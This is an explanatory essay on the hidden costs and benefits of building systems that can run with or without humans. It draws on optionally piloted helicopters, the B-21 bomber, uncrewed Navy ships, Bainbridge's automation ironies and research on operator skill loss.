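# The hidden costs of designing systems to run both with and without humans

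## What a dual-mode system is and what it can cost

Sikorsky, Lockheed Martin's helicopter maker, has built two versions of its Black Hawk that can fly with nobody on board. One of them, the UH-60MX, went to the US Army in March 2026. It still has a cockpit and can fly with the usual two pilots and a crew chief, with a reduced crew, or with no crew, according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal. The other, the U-Hawk, has cargo doors where the cockpit used to be. This change adds about 25% more room inside but leaves the payload weight roughly the same, according to TWZ's *UH-60 Black Hawk Cargo Drone With Clamshell Nose Breaks Cover*. The U-Hawk was also less proven. When the Army received the UH-60MX, Sikorsky still expected to begin U-Hawk test flights later in the year, according to Weitering (2026), in *U.S. Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk*.

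A dual-mode system, such as the UH-60MX, is designed to operate both with a human supervising or controlling it and without one. A purpose-built system, such as the U-Hawk, is designed for only one of those two ways of working, though someone on the ground still gives the U-Hawk its task from a tablet. Outside aviation, dual-mode systems include cars that drive themselves for part of a trip and then hand control back. They also include coding agents, which are AI systems that write software by running commands and editing files, and which can stop to request a person's approval or carry on alone. In supervised mode, the designers count on a person to watch, approve or take over, but in unsupervised mode they don't count on anyone to act while the system runs. In a handover, the system passes control to a person.

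Car engineers use the similar term "dual-mode vehicle" more narrowly. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a widely used vocabulary for automated driving, applies it to a vehicle that can make a complete trip either driverless or with a driver at the wheel. An interviewee in *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* said in July 2021 that nobody had yet designed one. A car that drives itself only in motorway traffic jams is a dual-mode system in the wider sense, but SAE classes it as a "conventional vehicle" because somebody has to drive the rest of the way.

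SAE also grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver constantly watches the road and steps in when necessary. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the person behind the wheel need not supervise it but must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system does all the driving under set conditions and, if something goes wrong, brings the car to a safe state without anyone's help. Levels 2 and 3 are therefore supervised modes, and Level 4 is unsupervised.

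An SAE level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so a single car can offer several levels. The level also describes the role that the designers have given the person, whatever the person actually does, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver in SAE's terms.

### The claim under test

The claim is that a dual-mode system may do worse in each mode than a system built for that mode alone. Without a crew, the UH-60MX hauls an empty cockpit. With a crew, it hauls computers and sensors that an ordinary Black Hawk does without. (The research programme behind it aimed at a "removable kit", as DefenseScoop's *Army receives first optionally piloted Black Hawk helicopter* (2026) describes it, which would spare crewed flights some of that load.)

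A dual-mode system that matched purpose-built rivals in both modes, at about the same price, would count against the claim. Evidence that the human option improves the unsupervised mode would too, for instance if pilots caught faults in early flights that would otherwise have destroyed the aircraft. Even if the claim is true, it may hardly matter to a buyer who needs both kinds of work. That buyer has to choose between one dual-mode system and two purpose-built ones, and the dual-mode system can be the better choice even if each purpose-built system is better at its own kind of work.

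Clean comparisons are rare because two products almost never differ only in whether they accommodate humans. Igor Cherepinsky, the director of Sikorsky Innovations, told TWZ that the flight computers in the U-Hawk, a Black Hawk without a cockpit, cost tens of thousands of dollars, while those in an aircraft rated to carry people cost hundreds of thousands. Some of this roughly tenfold saving comes from dropping the human rating and some from better sourcing. Sikorsky designed the U-Hawk's computers itself, whereas its earlier optionally piloted Black Hawk used components from existing suppliers, some of them more capable than the job required. Cherepinsky didn't say how much each change saved.

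### Where the costs fall

The most visible cost is equipment. Seats, controls, displays and crew stations take up room and money on every flight, even when nobody is aboard. This is a carried cost, meaning one that the human option imposes on every run, whether or not a human takes part. Carried costs are large in a helicopter but may be close to zero in software, since an unused approval screen adds no weight. The costs of the human option in software have to be looked for elsewhere.

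Keeping a role for a person can also constrain the design of the automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that if an operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow. Those may not be the best methods technically, so the system may perform worse than it would if nobody had to check it. This loss is easy to miss because nobody builds the faster version to compare.

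The amount of testing needed grows faster than the number of modes. A system with two modes needs tests of each mode and of the transition in each direction. The UH-60MX has three modes, so if it can switch between any two of them, there are six transitions to test. A handover is also harder to test than steady operation, because its success depends on what the person was doing just before it.

People also lose skill when they seldom have to act, and they stop watching a machine well when it seldom fails. Engineers call a person "out of the loop" when they have stopped following what an automated system is doing and are slow or wrong when needed. Researchers who study drivers look for this in takeover times, and the rate at which people approve a coding agent's requests is a similar hint.

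Finally, a person may be mistaken about which mode is active. Bainbridge, drawing on earlier experiments, stressed that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will have the same problems as a human team that hasn't settled who does what. The distinction between modes can be fine, as SAE's levels of driving automation show. Near the end of a motorway, a Level 3 car and a Level 4 car may both alert the person in the driver's seat to resume driving. The Level 3 car depends on the person to respond. The Level 4 car does not, since it will bring itself to a safe state if the person is asleep. Someone who has learned that the Level 4 alert is safe to ignore may make the dangerous mistake of ignoring the Level 3 alert too.

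### What the human option buys

A person on hand is a fallback for situations that the designers did not foresee. Bainbridge ends her paper by granting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. She adds that people also stay because automating some modes costs more than the product justifies, or because the public will not accept a risky system with nobody in it.

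The fallback is most useful early on, while the automation is still unreliable. According to FlightGlobal, Sikorsky tested the system with pilots in the cockpit as a safety back-up before the first Black Hawk flights with nobody on board, in 2022. A purpose-built uncrewed aircraft has no pilot even on its first flight, so a software fault that a pilot would have corrected can destroy it. The U-Hawk also benefits from this testing, since its autonomy software descends from the version that flew with pilots. Part of a purpose-built system's quality can therefore come from a dual-mode ancestor, which is a reason not to count the human option as pure overhead.

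Trust can also build in steps. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* describes a day when a Marine Corps team first watched a virtual helicopter fly missions in a simulator. Military pilots then flew the same missions in the simulator with the software as co-pilot, and finally the team commanded two real helicopters from a tablet. Lockheed Martin was showing its product to a customer, and its account doesn't measure whether anyone's trust grew. The sequence depends on a mode in which a pilot and the software share the work.

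The same machine can also switch between running with and without people. In an Army exercise in October 2022, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter*, pilots could land the aircraft, flip a switch and send it off with no one aboard.

### A simple model of when it pays

The simple arithmetic model below puts costs and benefits on one scale. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real system.

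Let C be the carried cost of the human option per run, G the gain from having a human on a run that needs one, and p the share of runs that do. Every run costs C, and a share p of runs brings in G, so the human option pays when

pG > C, or equivalently p > C/G.

With C = 5 and G = 40, p must exceed 5/40, or 12.5%. If the machine stays the same but the person is out of practice and helps only half as well, G drops to 20 and p must exceed 25%. A system that needs a human on 20% of its runs falls between those thresholds. Over 100 runs, its carried cost is 500. A practised human brings in 20 × 40 = 800 and is worth keeping, but an unpractised one brings in only 20 × 20 = 400 and is not.

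If people get practice only from real interventions, G will depend on p, and the expected gain will fall faster as interventions become rarer. Suppose G is 40 when people step in on 25% of runs, and shrinks in proportion to p below that point. Halving p to 12.5% then also halves G to 20, because people with less practice intervene less well. The expected gain per run falls by three quarters, from 10 to 2.5.

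Training can break that link by providing practice that real runs do not, but it must continue whether or not anything fails, so it adds to C. If training restores G to 40 and raises C from 5 to 8, the threshold is 20%, which is better than the 25% for an unpractised human but still worse than the original 12.5%.

Very large stakes can justify a human option that is rarely needed. If the human is needed on one run in a thousand and C = 5, the option is worthwhile as long as that run is worth more than 5,000, and a saved airliner is worth far more than a few seats and a control column. But people also have the least practice in these cases, so a designer who justifies the human option by the size of the disaster it might avert needs some evidence that the person could avert it. The model also leaves out the harm people do when they step in without cause. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant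 where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Why rare help may be poor help

Most of Bainbridge's paper explains why G should fall as p falls. It is largely about process industries, where a plant runs under automatic control and an operator waits to take over if something abnormal happens. Bainbridge observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

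Operators lose manual skill when they don't use it. An experienced operator changes the output of a process smoothly and with few movements, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After a long time spent monitoring, a formerly skilled operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet taking over demands more skill than usual, since something has probably already gone wrong. Knowledge also decays, because people easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience.

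An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

Citing laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, Bainbridge argued that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The plant has a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, so the person cannot check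 its decisions as it makes them.

Her remedies depend on how much time there is. The system should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and respond. When failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and the plant should not be built if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable. For the slower cases, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice. This led her to conclude that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. Of her ironies, this one bears most directly on the model.

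Bainbridge drew on plant experience and other people's experiments and measured little herself, so her paper explains why G might fall but doesn't estimate the size of the drop. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three fields, later found that the ironies she described remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog essay, applies her ironies to AI agents that do office work while a human operator monitors them.

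### Measuring the trade-off

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, ranging from systems that only gather or analyse information to systems that choose an action and carry it out. They ranked the conditions by degree of automation and correlated the ranks with people's results, where +1 would mean that more automation always went with better results and −1 that it always went with worse. The average correlation with performance was +0.51 while the automation worked, but −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task by hand. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation rose, with a correlation of −0.29. This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

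The drop was steepest where automation moved from analysing information to selecting the action. Among the six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Some of the six never measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure rests on very few experiments. It does fit Bainbridge's reasoning, because a person who no longer has to choose the action has little need to keep following events.

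These results bear on G for dual-mode systems. They suggest that automation good enough to make an unsupervised mode attractive also tends to leave people less able to take over from it. They do not settle the claim under test, because the experiments compared people who had more automation with people who had less, and did not compare either group with a machine built to work alone.

Critics have mainly objected that most of the participants were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning studied licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what had been predicted, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex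 technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not apply to complex systems at all.

Three of the researchers behind the meta-analysis replied, with another co-author, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected mainly that the automation had not failed in the simulator. It guided crews through procedures and kept working when a valve in the plant broke, so it is no surprise that more automation did no harm. They added that only eight crews took part in each condition, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did show the predicted trend. The objection about the valve is strong, since the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. But Wickens and colleagues also conceded that their 18 experiments lacked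 real operators in complex settings, and said the question was still open there. Skilled crews may hold up better than students did, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

Results in driving research also vary. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who do other tasks in a highly automated car are less aware of the situation than during manual driving. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed for partial automation, where the driver is supposed to keep watching.

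Design can reduce the loss. According to a presentation on a NASA site, transparency, which supports people's awareness of the situation, can lessen the problems that follow when heavy automation fails. Leaving people a real decision may also help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), the computer located and identified targets, and the pilot made the final decision on releasing a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. Someone held in reserve for a system that normally runs alone has no such decision to make.

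## Aircraft with an optional cockpit

Engineers can weigh a cockpit, so aircraft provide unusually concrete figures for the burden of keeping a human option. They also show the option's benefits, since a new aircraft is often easier to test with a pilot in it.

### What a cockpit adds

A crew needs seats, controls, displays, breathable air, a bearable temperature, a view outside and a way to escape. Armed Forces Journal's *The Case for Optionally Manned Aircraft* (2012) goes through these needs and tries to estimate the penalty they impose on the design. Most of that penalty is weight. The crew and their equipment also take up space that could hold fuel or cargo. The view outside limits the shape of the aircraft, which is a problem for a stealth design that relies on its shape to reflect little energy back to the radar. In a small combat aircraft, making room for a pilot can also force the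 engine and weapons into worse positions.

A crew also needs flight controls with several backups. The article adds no cost for these, because any modern combat aircraft would have them anyway. Such aircraft are unstable by design, so computers have to correct them constantly. Leaving out the cost is reasonable for a bomber but less so for a cheap cargo aircraft, as the much lower price of the flight computers in Sikorsky's U-Hawk suggests.

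### The 2012 estimates

When the article appeared, the US Air Force was planning the Long Range Strike Bomber, which became the B-21 Raider. The article argues that the bomber should be able to fly with or without a crew, so the figures it gives are those of an advocate. Some come from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, and others from interviews with unnamed aircraft designers.

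In an aircraft of fighter size or smaller, a single-seat cockpit might account for 17 to 30% of the empty weight, which excludes fuel and payload. Cost tends to rise with weight, so the cockpit also makes the aircraft more expensive. The bomber would be far larger because it had to fly 5,000 nautical miles and carry more than 10,000 pounds of payload. According to the article, its two-pilot cockpit would weigh about 6,000 pounds (2,700 kg), or 4 to 6% of the empty weight, which implies an empty weight of 100,000 to 150,000 pounds. Filling the cockpit space with fuel instead would extend the range by less than 100 nautical miles, or about 2%.

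According to the article, a cockpit stops being a significant compromise in a stealth aircraft at an empty weight of about 30,000 pounds and a fuselage length of 45 to 50 feet. This threshold mainly concerns shape. The payload bay's size, especially its height, largely determines the shape of a large stealth aircraft, so the cockpit changes little. But the bomber's 6,000-pound cockpit would make up 20% of the weight of a 30,000-pound aircraft, which is within the range given for small aircraft. A single-seat cockpit would be lighter, but the article gives no weight for one. The conclusion that aircraft above the threshold incur only "marginal costs" may therefore be right about shape, but the article's figures don't support it on weight until the aircraft is much bigger. The article says that the real break-even point deserves serious study.

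The article then converts these percentages into numbers of bombers. Suppose the Air Force has $55 billion, enough for 100 aircraft at $550 million each. If it would otherwise buy a bomber that only a crew can fly, adding the unmanned option mostly means adding communications equipment, at $2 million to $3 million per aircraft. That raises the price by less than 1%, so the Air Force could still buy 99 bombers. If it would otherwise buy a bomber with no cockpit, adding the human option means adding a cockpit. At the top of the 4 to 6% range, and if cost rises in proportion to weight, the Air Force could buy 100/1.06, or about 94 bombers.

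The opportunity cost of one to six bombers in a hundred therefore covers two different capabilities. Being able to fly without a crew costs one bomber. Being able to fly with a crew costs six, and only this figure measures the carried cost of the human option.

According to the article, 6% is an overestimate. The designers said that an aircraft without a cockpit would need ballast towards the front, which would probably cancel the weight saving. The extra cost would then be little more than that of the cockpit equipment, about $500,000 per aircraft. For 100 bombers, that is $50 million, compared with $3.3 billion at the full 6%.

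The main saving to set against this comes from testing. The designers said that people widely underestimate how hard it is to test an aircraft's flight limits and its control software at the same time. They thought the test programme might be 12 months shorter with a crew on board than for a purely unmanned aircraft. Estimates of the money saved go as high as $500 million, and a pilot who prevented one crash in testing would save a $550 million aircraft.

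Whether these savings pay for the cockpit depends largely on the ballast. If the designers are right about it, the testing savings could be ten times the cost of the cockpit. If the full 6% applies, the savings from testing and one prevented crash cover less than a third of the cost. The article's only evidence for the ballast claim is its interviews. A designer starting from scratch might be able to balance the aircraft with fuel or electronics instead of dead weight.

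### The B-21

Some senior officers doubted that the bomber should ever fly without a crew. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, had not seen a good argument that flying it uncrewed offered any significant advantage for its mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nary a Binary Issue*. Retired Lieutenant General Christopher Miller said that avoiding risk to the crew was not a sufficient reason to remove the pilots. His test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Manned, Unmanned on the Merits*, was whether removing them would let the bomber do something it could not do with people on board.

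The idea of an unmanned option persisted despite these doubts. *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that a 2015 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general recorded at least a wish for an optionally piloted mode, or for a way to add one quickly. The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet, *B-21 Raider*, describes the aircraft as "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations".

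In July 2022 Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, explained why the Air Force had dropped plans for an unmanned companion to the B-21 with a similar range (Edwards, 2022, *Frank Kendall*). He said that removing the crew can make a relatively small aircraft much cheaper, but that on a large one "you don't gain that much", because the crew is a small part of the weight and cost. His reasoning also applies to the B-21's own cockpit, which he was not discussing, and it fits the 2012 estimates. He gave no figures, so his remark does not help to choose between 6% and less than 1%.

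The Air Force later considered a smaller change to the crew. In 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Global Strike Command, recommended one pilot and one weapon systems officer, according to TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*. The Air Force chose two pilots instead in July 2026. Its announcement, *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, cites a "careful analysis of the B-21's advanced capabilities" but gives no details. Bussiere's successor, General Stephen Davis, had told TWZ in January that the older B-2 ended up with two pilots partly because of its cost and the number being built. If the same reasoning applied to the B-21, the aircraft's cost was a reason to include a second pilot.

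Little is publicly known about the unmanned option now, and the July announcement does not mention it. Trevithick reports strong signs that the design includes a high level of automation, which might someday allow flight without pilots. The Air Force plans to begin fielding the bomber in 2027 with two pilots, so for now the unused option is the ability to fly without a crew. The 2012 article estimated the cost of that option at about one bomber in a hundred. Its author saw little reason to believe that automated mission planning and target recognition would be ready within a decade, and wanted a bomber that could later fly without a crew after software upgrades.

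### Sikorsky's two Black Hawks

A Black Hawk weighs well under 30,000 pounds empty, so its cockpit should matter more than a bomber's. Sikorsky has nevertheless kept the cockpit in one version, the UH-60MX, and removed it from another, the U-Hawk.

The Army already owns hundreds of Black Hawks with cockpits. It is using the UH-60MX as the main testbed for an autonomy kit it hopes to install across that fleet, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026). The Army has already paid for these cockpits, and removing them would mean rebuilding each helicopter's nose. The conversion still requires new equipment, because the UH-60MX replaces mechanical flight controls with electronic ones. Jason Wrigley, a business development director at Sikorsky, said in July 2026 that the company was working to make flight with two pilots,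 one or none a standard Black Hawk capability. He put the company's experience with autonomous Black Hawks at around 1,000 flight hours, according to The Aviationist's *Sikorsky Details Armed Black Hawk and U-Hawk Plans* (2026). In March, however, AIN's *Three Sikorsky Demonstrators Target First Flights in 2026* (2026) reported more than 1,000 hours for the autonomy software across more than 20 platforms, so the Black Hawk's share may be smaller.

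The U-Hawk has 25% more cargo space than a crewed Black Hawk, so larger loads fit inside. It can carry four standard military containers instead of two, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Converts BLACK HAWK® Into U-Hawk™, A Battle-Ready Autonomous UAS* (2025), although TWZ reports that some of the four would hang underneath. It also has room inside for a pod of six artillery rockets, which crewed Black Hawks have carried on a sling. The helicopter can deliver such a load much farther when it is inside. The new doors and ramp let a ground vehicle drive on and off, and soldiers can load cargo while the rotors are turning.

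Sikorsky expects the U-Hawk to carry up to 7,000 pounds inside or 9,000 pounds underneath, with a combined limit of 10,000 pounds, roughly in line with a crewed UH-60L. Both helicopters have the same maximum gross weight, and the U-Hawk's doors, ramp and actuators presumably use up some of the weight saved by removing the cockpit. Removing the cockpit gives the U-Hawk more room and makes it easier to load, benefits that the 2012 article's weight percentages do not measure.

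The U-Hawk does not appear to have flown yet. On 13 October 2026, *Sikorsky quer manter o Black Hawk em operação até 2070* (Valduga, 2026) described its first flight as still to come. Later that month, Sikorsky's product page, *S-70UAS™ U-Hawk™ Fully Autonomous Helicopter* (Lockheed Martin), still listed the flight for 2026, and no report of it had appeared by early December. Sikorsky has built the aircraft and shown it to the public, so the extra space is real, but the aircraft's range, payload and running costs remain the maker's projections.

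It is also unclear who will buy the U-Hawk. According to Shephard Media's *AUSA 2025* (2025), there was no apparent requirement for such a large uncrewed aircraft. When The Aviationist asked in July 2026 whether the US Army had committed to being the first customer for the U-Hawk or for Sikorsky's armed Black Hawk, Wrigley described demonstrations but did not mention any U-Hawk order.

A rival aircraft, also converted from the older UH-60L, keeps the option of a pilot and is already flying. On 19 November 2026, Near Earth Autonomy's RUC-60 took off, avoided obstacles and landed by itself in Tennessee. People on the ground sent it commands from more than 45 nautical miles away, according to Ryan (2026), in *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance*. Near Earth is developing it to carry up to 8,000 pounds of cargo under an Army initiative. The RUC-60 is ahead of the U-Hawk in development,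 but keeping the pilot's seat may not be the reason, because the two companies had different partners, funding and starting points.

### Pilots on board for the test flights

A manufacturer can also put pilots in a prototype and leave the cockpit out of the finished aircraft. Airbus is doing this with the U145, an uncrewed version of its H145 helicopter. The final design has no cockpit and a cargo door in the nose, but the prototype first flew in November 2026 with a pilot and a flight test engineer aboard. Airbus said this let it check the technology "without facing the strict regulatory constraints imposed on pure uncrewed aircraft", according to AIN's *Airbus Starts Flight Campaign With Autonomous H145 Helicopter* (2026).

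The U145 weakens part of the 2012 case for optional crewing. If pilots can do the early testing in a prototype, the production aircraft does not need a cockpit. This works best when a crewed version already exists, as the H145 does for the U145, but the Air Force had no crewed version of its new bomber. Airbus will presumably still need to test the U145's final shape with nobody aboard, because replacing the cockpit with a door changes the nose.

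A NASA study suggests how much an onboard pilot affects testing. In *Manned Versus Unmanned Risk and Complexity Considerations for Future Midsized X-planes*, Lechniak and Melton asked 22 specialists, including pilots and engineers, to compare three ways of flying a future experimental aircraft: with a pilot on board, with a pilot flying it in real time from the ground, or on a programmed route with a pilot on the ground who monitored the aircraft and could change its path. The aircraft would be at least about the size of a Gulfstream III business jet, with an empty weight of 14,000 to 40,000 pounds. The panel scored 54 topics from 0 to 5 for complexity, risk or both, with higher scores for greater difficulty.

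| Total score | Pilot on board | Pilot flying from the ground | Autonomous, with a pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity (48 topics) | 84 | 145 | 162 |
| Risk (45 topics) | 72 | 118 | 131 |

The piloted aircraft did worse on a few complexity topics. Emergency escape scored 4 with a pilot aboard and 1 without, and environmental control, such as heating and cooling, scored 4 against 2. But most of the large differences favoured the piloted aircraft. Automatic flight and landing systems, for instance, scored 1 for it and 5 for the autonomous one.

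These totals are sums of the panel's judgements, and some of the topics overlap. Six of the complexity topics concern radio links or the system that ends the flight of an uncontrollable aircraft, and a piloted aircraft scores almost nothing on them. Without these topics, the complexity totals would be 83, 127 and 147, so the overlap accounts for only a modest part of the gap.

Lechniak and Melton traced much more of the pattern to a local instruction governing flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the most likely test site. Under the base's practices, an uncrewed aircraft of this size would count as unproven for at least its first five flights. Early flights often have to take place on Saturdays in airspace cleared of other traffic. A software update can make the aircraft unproven again, and the team then has to repeat the qualification flights. The base has a work area with lighter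 restrictions for uncrewed aircraft, but only at or below 10,000 feet and below 120 knots, which was too limiting for the planned research.

Two assumptions also favoured having a pilot. The planned research was about aerodynamics, so the study counted any work on autonomy as a distraction, whereas for Airbus or Sikorsky that work is a large part of the product. The study also treated losing the aircraft as equivalent to losing a pilot, on the grounds that either would end the programme, so it gave the uncrewed options little credit for keeping people out of danger.

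The study therefore supports the 2012 article's claim that a pilot on board simplifies testing, but much of the benefit comes from rules that treat uncrewed aircraft more strictly. Airbus's explanation for the crew on the U145 suggests such rules still matter. If regulators relaxed them, a pilot would simplify testing less, but might still save an aircraft when something unexpected happened.

### Rescue and firefighting

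A cockpit is easier to justify when the aircraft regularly needs a crew. In the pG > C model, rescue helicopters have a high p. *Optionally piloted aircraft* (Pearl and Adams, 2026) argues for keeping the option because danger varies greatly from one mission to the next. A crew could fly the helicopter on an ordinary rescue and stay behind when it has to enter a combat zone. Over a wildfire, an uncrewed helicopter could fly into a canyon, or lower than would be safe for a pilot. It could also help when there are more fires than available pilots. Converting an existing helicopter takes less time and money than designing a new drone, and the operator can maintain the converted helicopter alongside the rest of the fleet.

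Demand for optionally piloted aircraft has been slow to develop. According to Pearl and Adams, search and rescue agencies in Norway, Italy, the UK and France have none in service. The US Coast Guard uses separate drones alongside its crewed aircraft instead of aircraft that can fly either way. Evacuating casualties without a crew remains controversial, and autonomy is still limited in ambiguous situations. The usefulness of autonomous aircraft for fighting wildfires is still largely a forecast, and Texas is sponsoring a multi-year trial with modified UH-60Ls to test it.

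The best operational record comes from military cargo flights. Between 2011 and 2014, the US Marine Corps used the uncrewed version of the K-MAX helicopter to deliver more than 4.5 million pounds of supplies to bases in Afghanistan. Pearl and Adams call it the only optionally piloted aircraft to have flown operational missions in combat. The deliveries show that an uncrewed helicopter can do useful work in a war zone, but not that having a cockpit helped. The manufacturer, Kaman, announced in 2023 that it would stop producing the K-MAX.

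### Size, and who oversees the flight

Two pilots need roughly the same room in any aircraft, so a cockpit's share of the weight falls as the aircraft grows. Manufacturers' choices partly follow this pattern. Airbus began the VSR700 as an optionally piloted version of the Cabri G2, a light two-seat helicopter, but the French Navy moved the programme to a fully uncrewed design. The U145, with a maximum take-off weight of 3,800 kg, will also lose its cockpit. The B-21, by far the largest aircraft here, keeps one. Designers are still trying both approaches in aircraft the size of a Black Hawk, where the choice depends less on weight than on whether the buyer already owns crewed helicopters and whether it wants to load cargo through the nose.

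Removing the crew from the aircraft moves the job of overseeing the flight elsewhere, which has its own costs. According to the 2012 article, existing and planned satellite networks could have carried simple commands to a purely unmanned bomber, but long surveillance missions would have needed a new constellation, adding tens of billions of dollars to a $50 billion programme. A cockpit would at least have postponed that expense.

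Two pilots on board oversee the B-21. Either the crew or people at a ground station can oversee the UH-60MX. The U-Hawk's software plans the flight, and its tablet operator can work beside the helicopter or hand control to a central command that can adjust speed and altitude more finely. In a test, Airbus demonstrated control of its uncrewed UH-72 Logistics Connector from several distant sites, according to Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). Near Earth intends the RUC-60 to fly with no crew and without continuous contact with the ground, so nobody may be overseeing it for parts of a flight.

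## Navy ships and army vehicles with an optional crew

Keeping the option of a human crew probably costs more on a ship than on a large aircraft. A pilot needs a seat for a few hours, but sailors may live on board for weeks and need bunks and a kitchen. The option is also more useful on a ship, because the crew makes repairs. A navy that leaves its sailors ashore can omit the bunks and kitchen, but nobody will be on board to change a blocked fuel filter in the middle of the Pacific.

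### Test ships that could carry a crew

The US Navy began its work on large uncrewed vessels with ships that could sail with or without a crew. One of them, Ranger, came from Overlord, a Pentagon project that produced four vessels and ended in December 2021. The office that ran Overlord had invested about $370 million in uncrewed vessels over three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), a background paper for Congress. That money paid for control software as well as hulls, so the price of each ship can't be worked out from the total. Ranger and a similar vessel, Mariner, now belong to the Navy group that works out how to use uncrewed ships. In 2021, the Pentagon released a video of Ranger firing an SM-6 missile from a modular launcher.

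TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law From Navy's Drone Ship* gives the main reasons for having people on board. Even a skeleton crew can repair a fault immediately. Without a crew, the machinery has to be highly reliable, and the software has to steer safely through water that may be full of other ships. It is also unclear how an uncrewed ship sailing alone would be protected. These are good reasons to put people on a test ship, because the Navy is still testing whether the machinery and software are ready.

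For a time, the Navy's plans for operational ships looked similar. It wanted large vessels of 1,000 to 2,000 tons, which it called unmanned, but the Congressional Research Service (2025) wrote that these "might be more accurately described as optionally or lightly manned ships".

### What people need from a hull

Sailors need berths, a galley and toilets, which need fresh water, drainage, ventilation and power. Sailors also need passageways to reach their work and escape from a fire. A passageway alongside an engine makes the hull wider, and a wider hull generally takes more power to push through the water, which means a larger engine or more fuel. Violent rolling in a storm can injure a crew but may leave bolted-down machinery unharmed, so a designer with no crew to protect can accept rougher motion.

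Almost all of this cost applies on every voyage, because the ship carries its berths and passageways even if a crew comes aboard only twice a year.

Navy officers who work with these vessels think the option of a crew adds considerable cost. Captain Matt Lewis, who manages the Navy's unmanned maritime programmes, said in August 2025 that the option adds many requirements and makes a vessel more expensive and complicated, according to TWZ. Captain Garrett Miller, who commanded the group that operates Ranger and Mariner, told reporters, "We definitely want unmanned. Period." Both officers spoke for the buyer and had experience with optionally crewed ships, so their views carry more weight than a shipbuilder's would. Neither gave a figure, and nothing published about these ships is as specific as the 4 to 6% of empty weight that designers once estimated for a bomber's cockpit.

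### A ship designed never to carry anyone

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to show what a designer could do without these constraints. Its No Manning Required Ship programme required that nobody ever be on board at sea, even during refuelling, according to DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022). The contractor, Serco, wrote software that generated millions of possible designs. Serco used them to develop a set of ships of 170 to 270 metric tons, then refined these into one, called Defiant.

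Defiant is 180 feet (55 metres) long and weighs 240 metric tons without fuel or cargo. Greg Avicola, who managed the programme, said that the ship was "no wider than she must be to fit the largest piece of hardware" because it needed no passageways for people (DARPA, 2025). He also said that it could work normally in sea state 5, when waves reach about four metres, and survive much higher seas. The hull is simple enough that yards which normally service yachts, tugs and workboats can build and maintain it. DARPA also expected the design to lower cost, reduce drag, and improve protection against detection and tampering.

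These are the hopes of the agency that paid for the ship. Nobody can directly measure the effect of leaving out bunks and a galley, because no version of Defiant has been built with them for comparison.

DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the trials, calls reliability "the new hardest problem" for a ship with no crew aboard to make repairs. Defiant's designers assumed that some equipment would fail and included enough spare capacity for the ship to carry on, which DARPA calls "graceful degradation". Power comes from several separate sources, backed by large batteries. The ship was meant to meet all its requirements, at 15 knots or more, after a year at sea without repairs.

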